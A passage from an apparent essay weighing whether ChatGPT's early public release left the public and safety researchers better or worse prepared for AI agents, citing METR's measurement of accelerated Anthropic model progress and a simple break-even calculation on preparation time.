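There is conflicting evidence about what caused the latest acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from Anthropic's own AI, though Anthropic had most of the supporting evidence removed from the public report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their explanation would mean that the investment boom ChatGPT helped to start is still bringing stronger agents closer. If METR is right, a similar acceleration would probably have happened whenever models became good enough to help with research, even without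 ChatGPT.

The last reply is that secrecy would have left the public unprepared, but slower public releases would have avoided that too. Public releases also have not ended secrecy. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic trained three models better than any it has released, and outsiders know about them mainly because it invited METR in.

A rough calculation shows what the fifth condition requires. ChatGPT came out 692 days before Claude's computer use. Suppose that its release brought that first agent forward by *a* days, and that a day of preparation without public chatbots is worth a fraction *u* of a day with them. Releasing ChatGPT when OpenAI did left people better prepared only if

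692 > (692 + *a*)*u*

*u* has to be below about 0.65 if the release brought agents forward by a year, and below 0.79 if it brought them forward by six months.

For the general public, *u* was probably low, because people who had never used a chatbot would have learned very little about chatbots from the news. Most governments were in a similar position, although the EU had started work on its law before ChatGPT. For safety researchers, *u* may have been much closer to 1, because they could already study language models through OpenAI's API, and they learned more about prompt injection from weak agents than from chatbots. Early release may therefore have given the public more time but left less for the researchers who were supposed to make agents safe.
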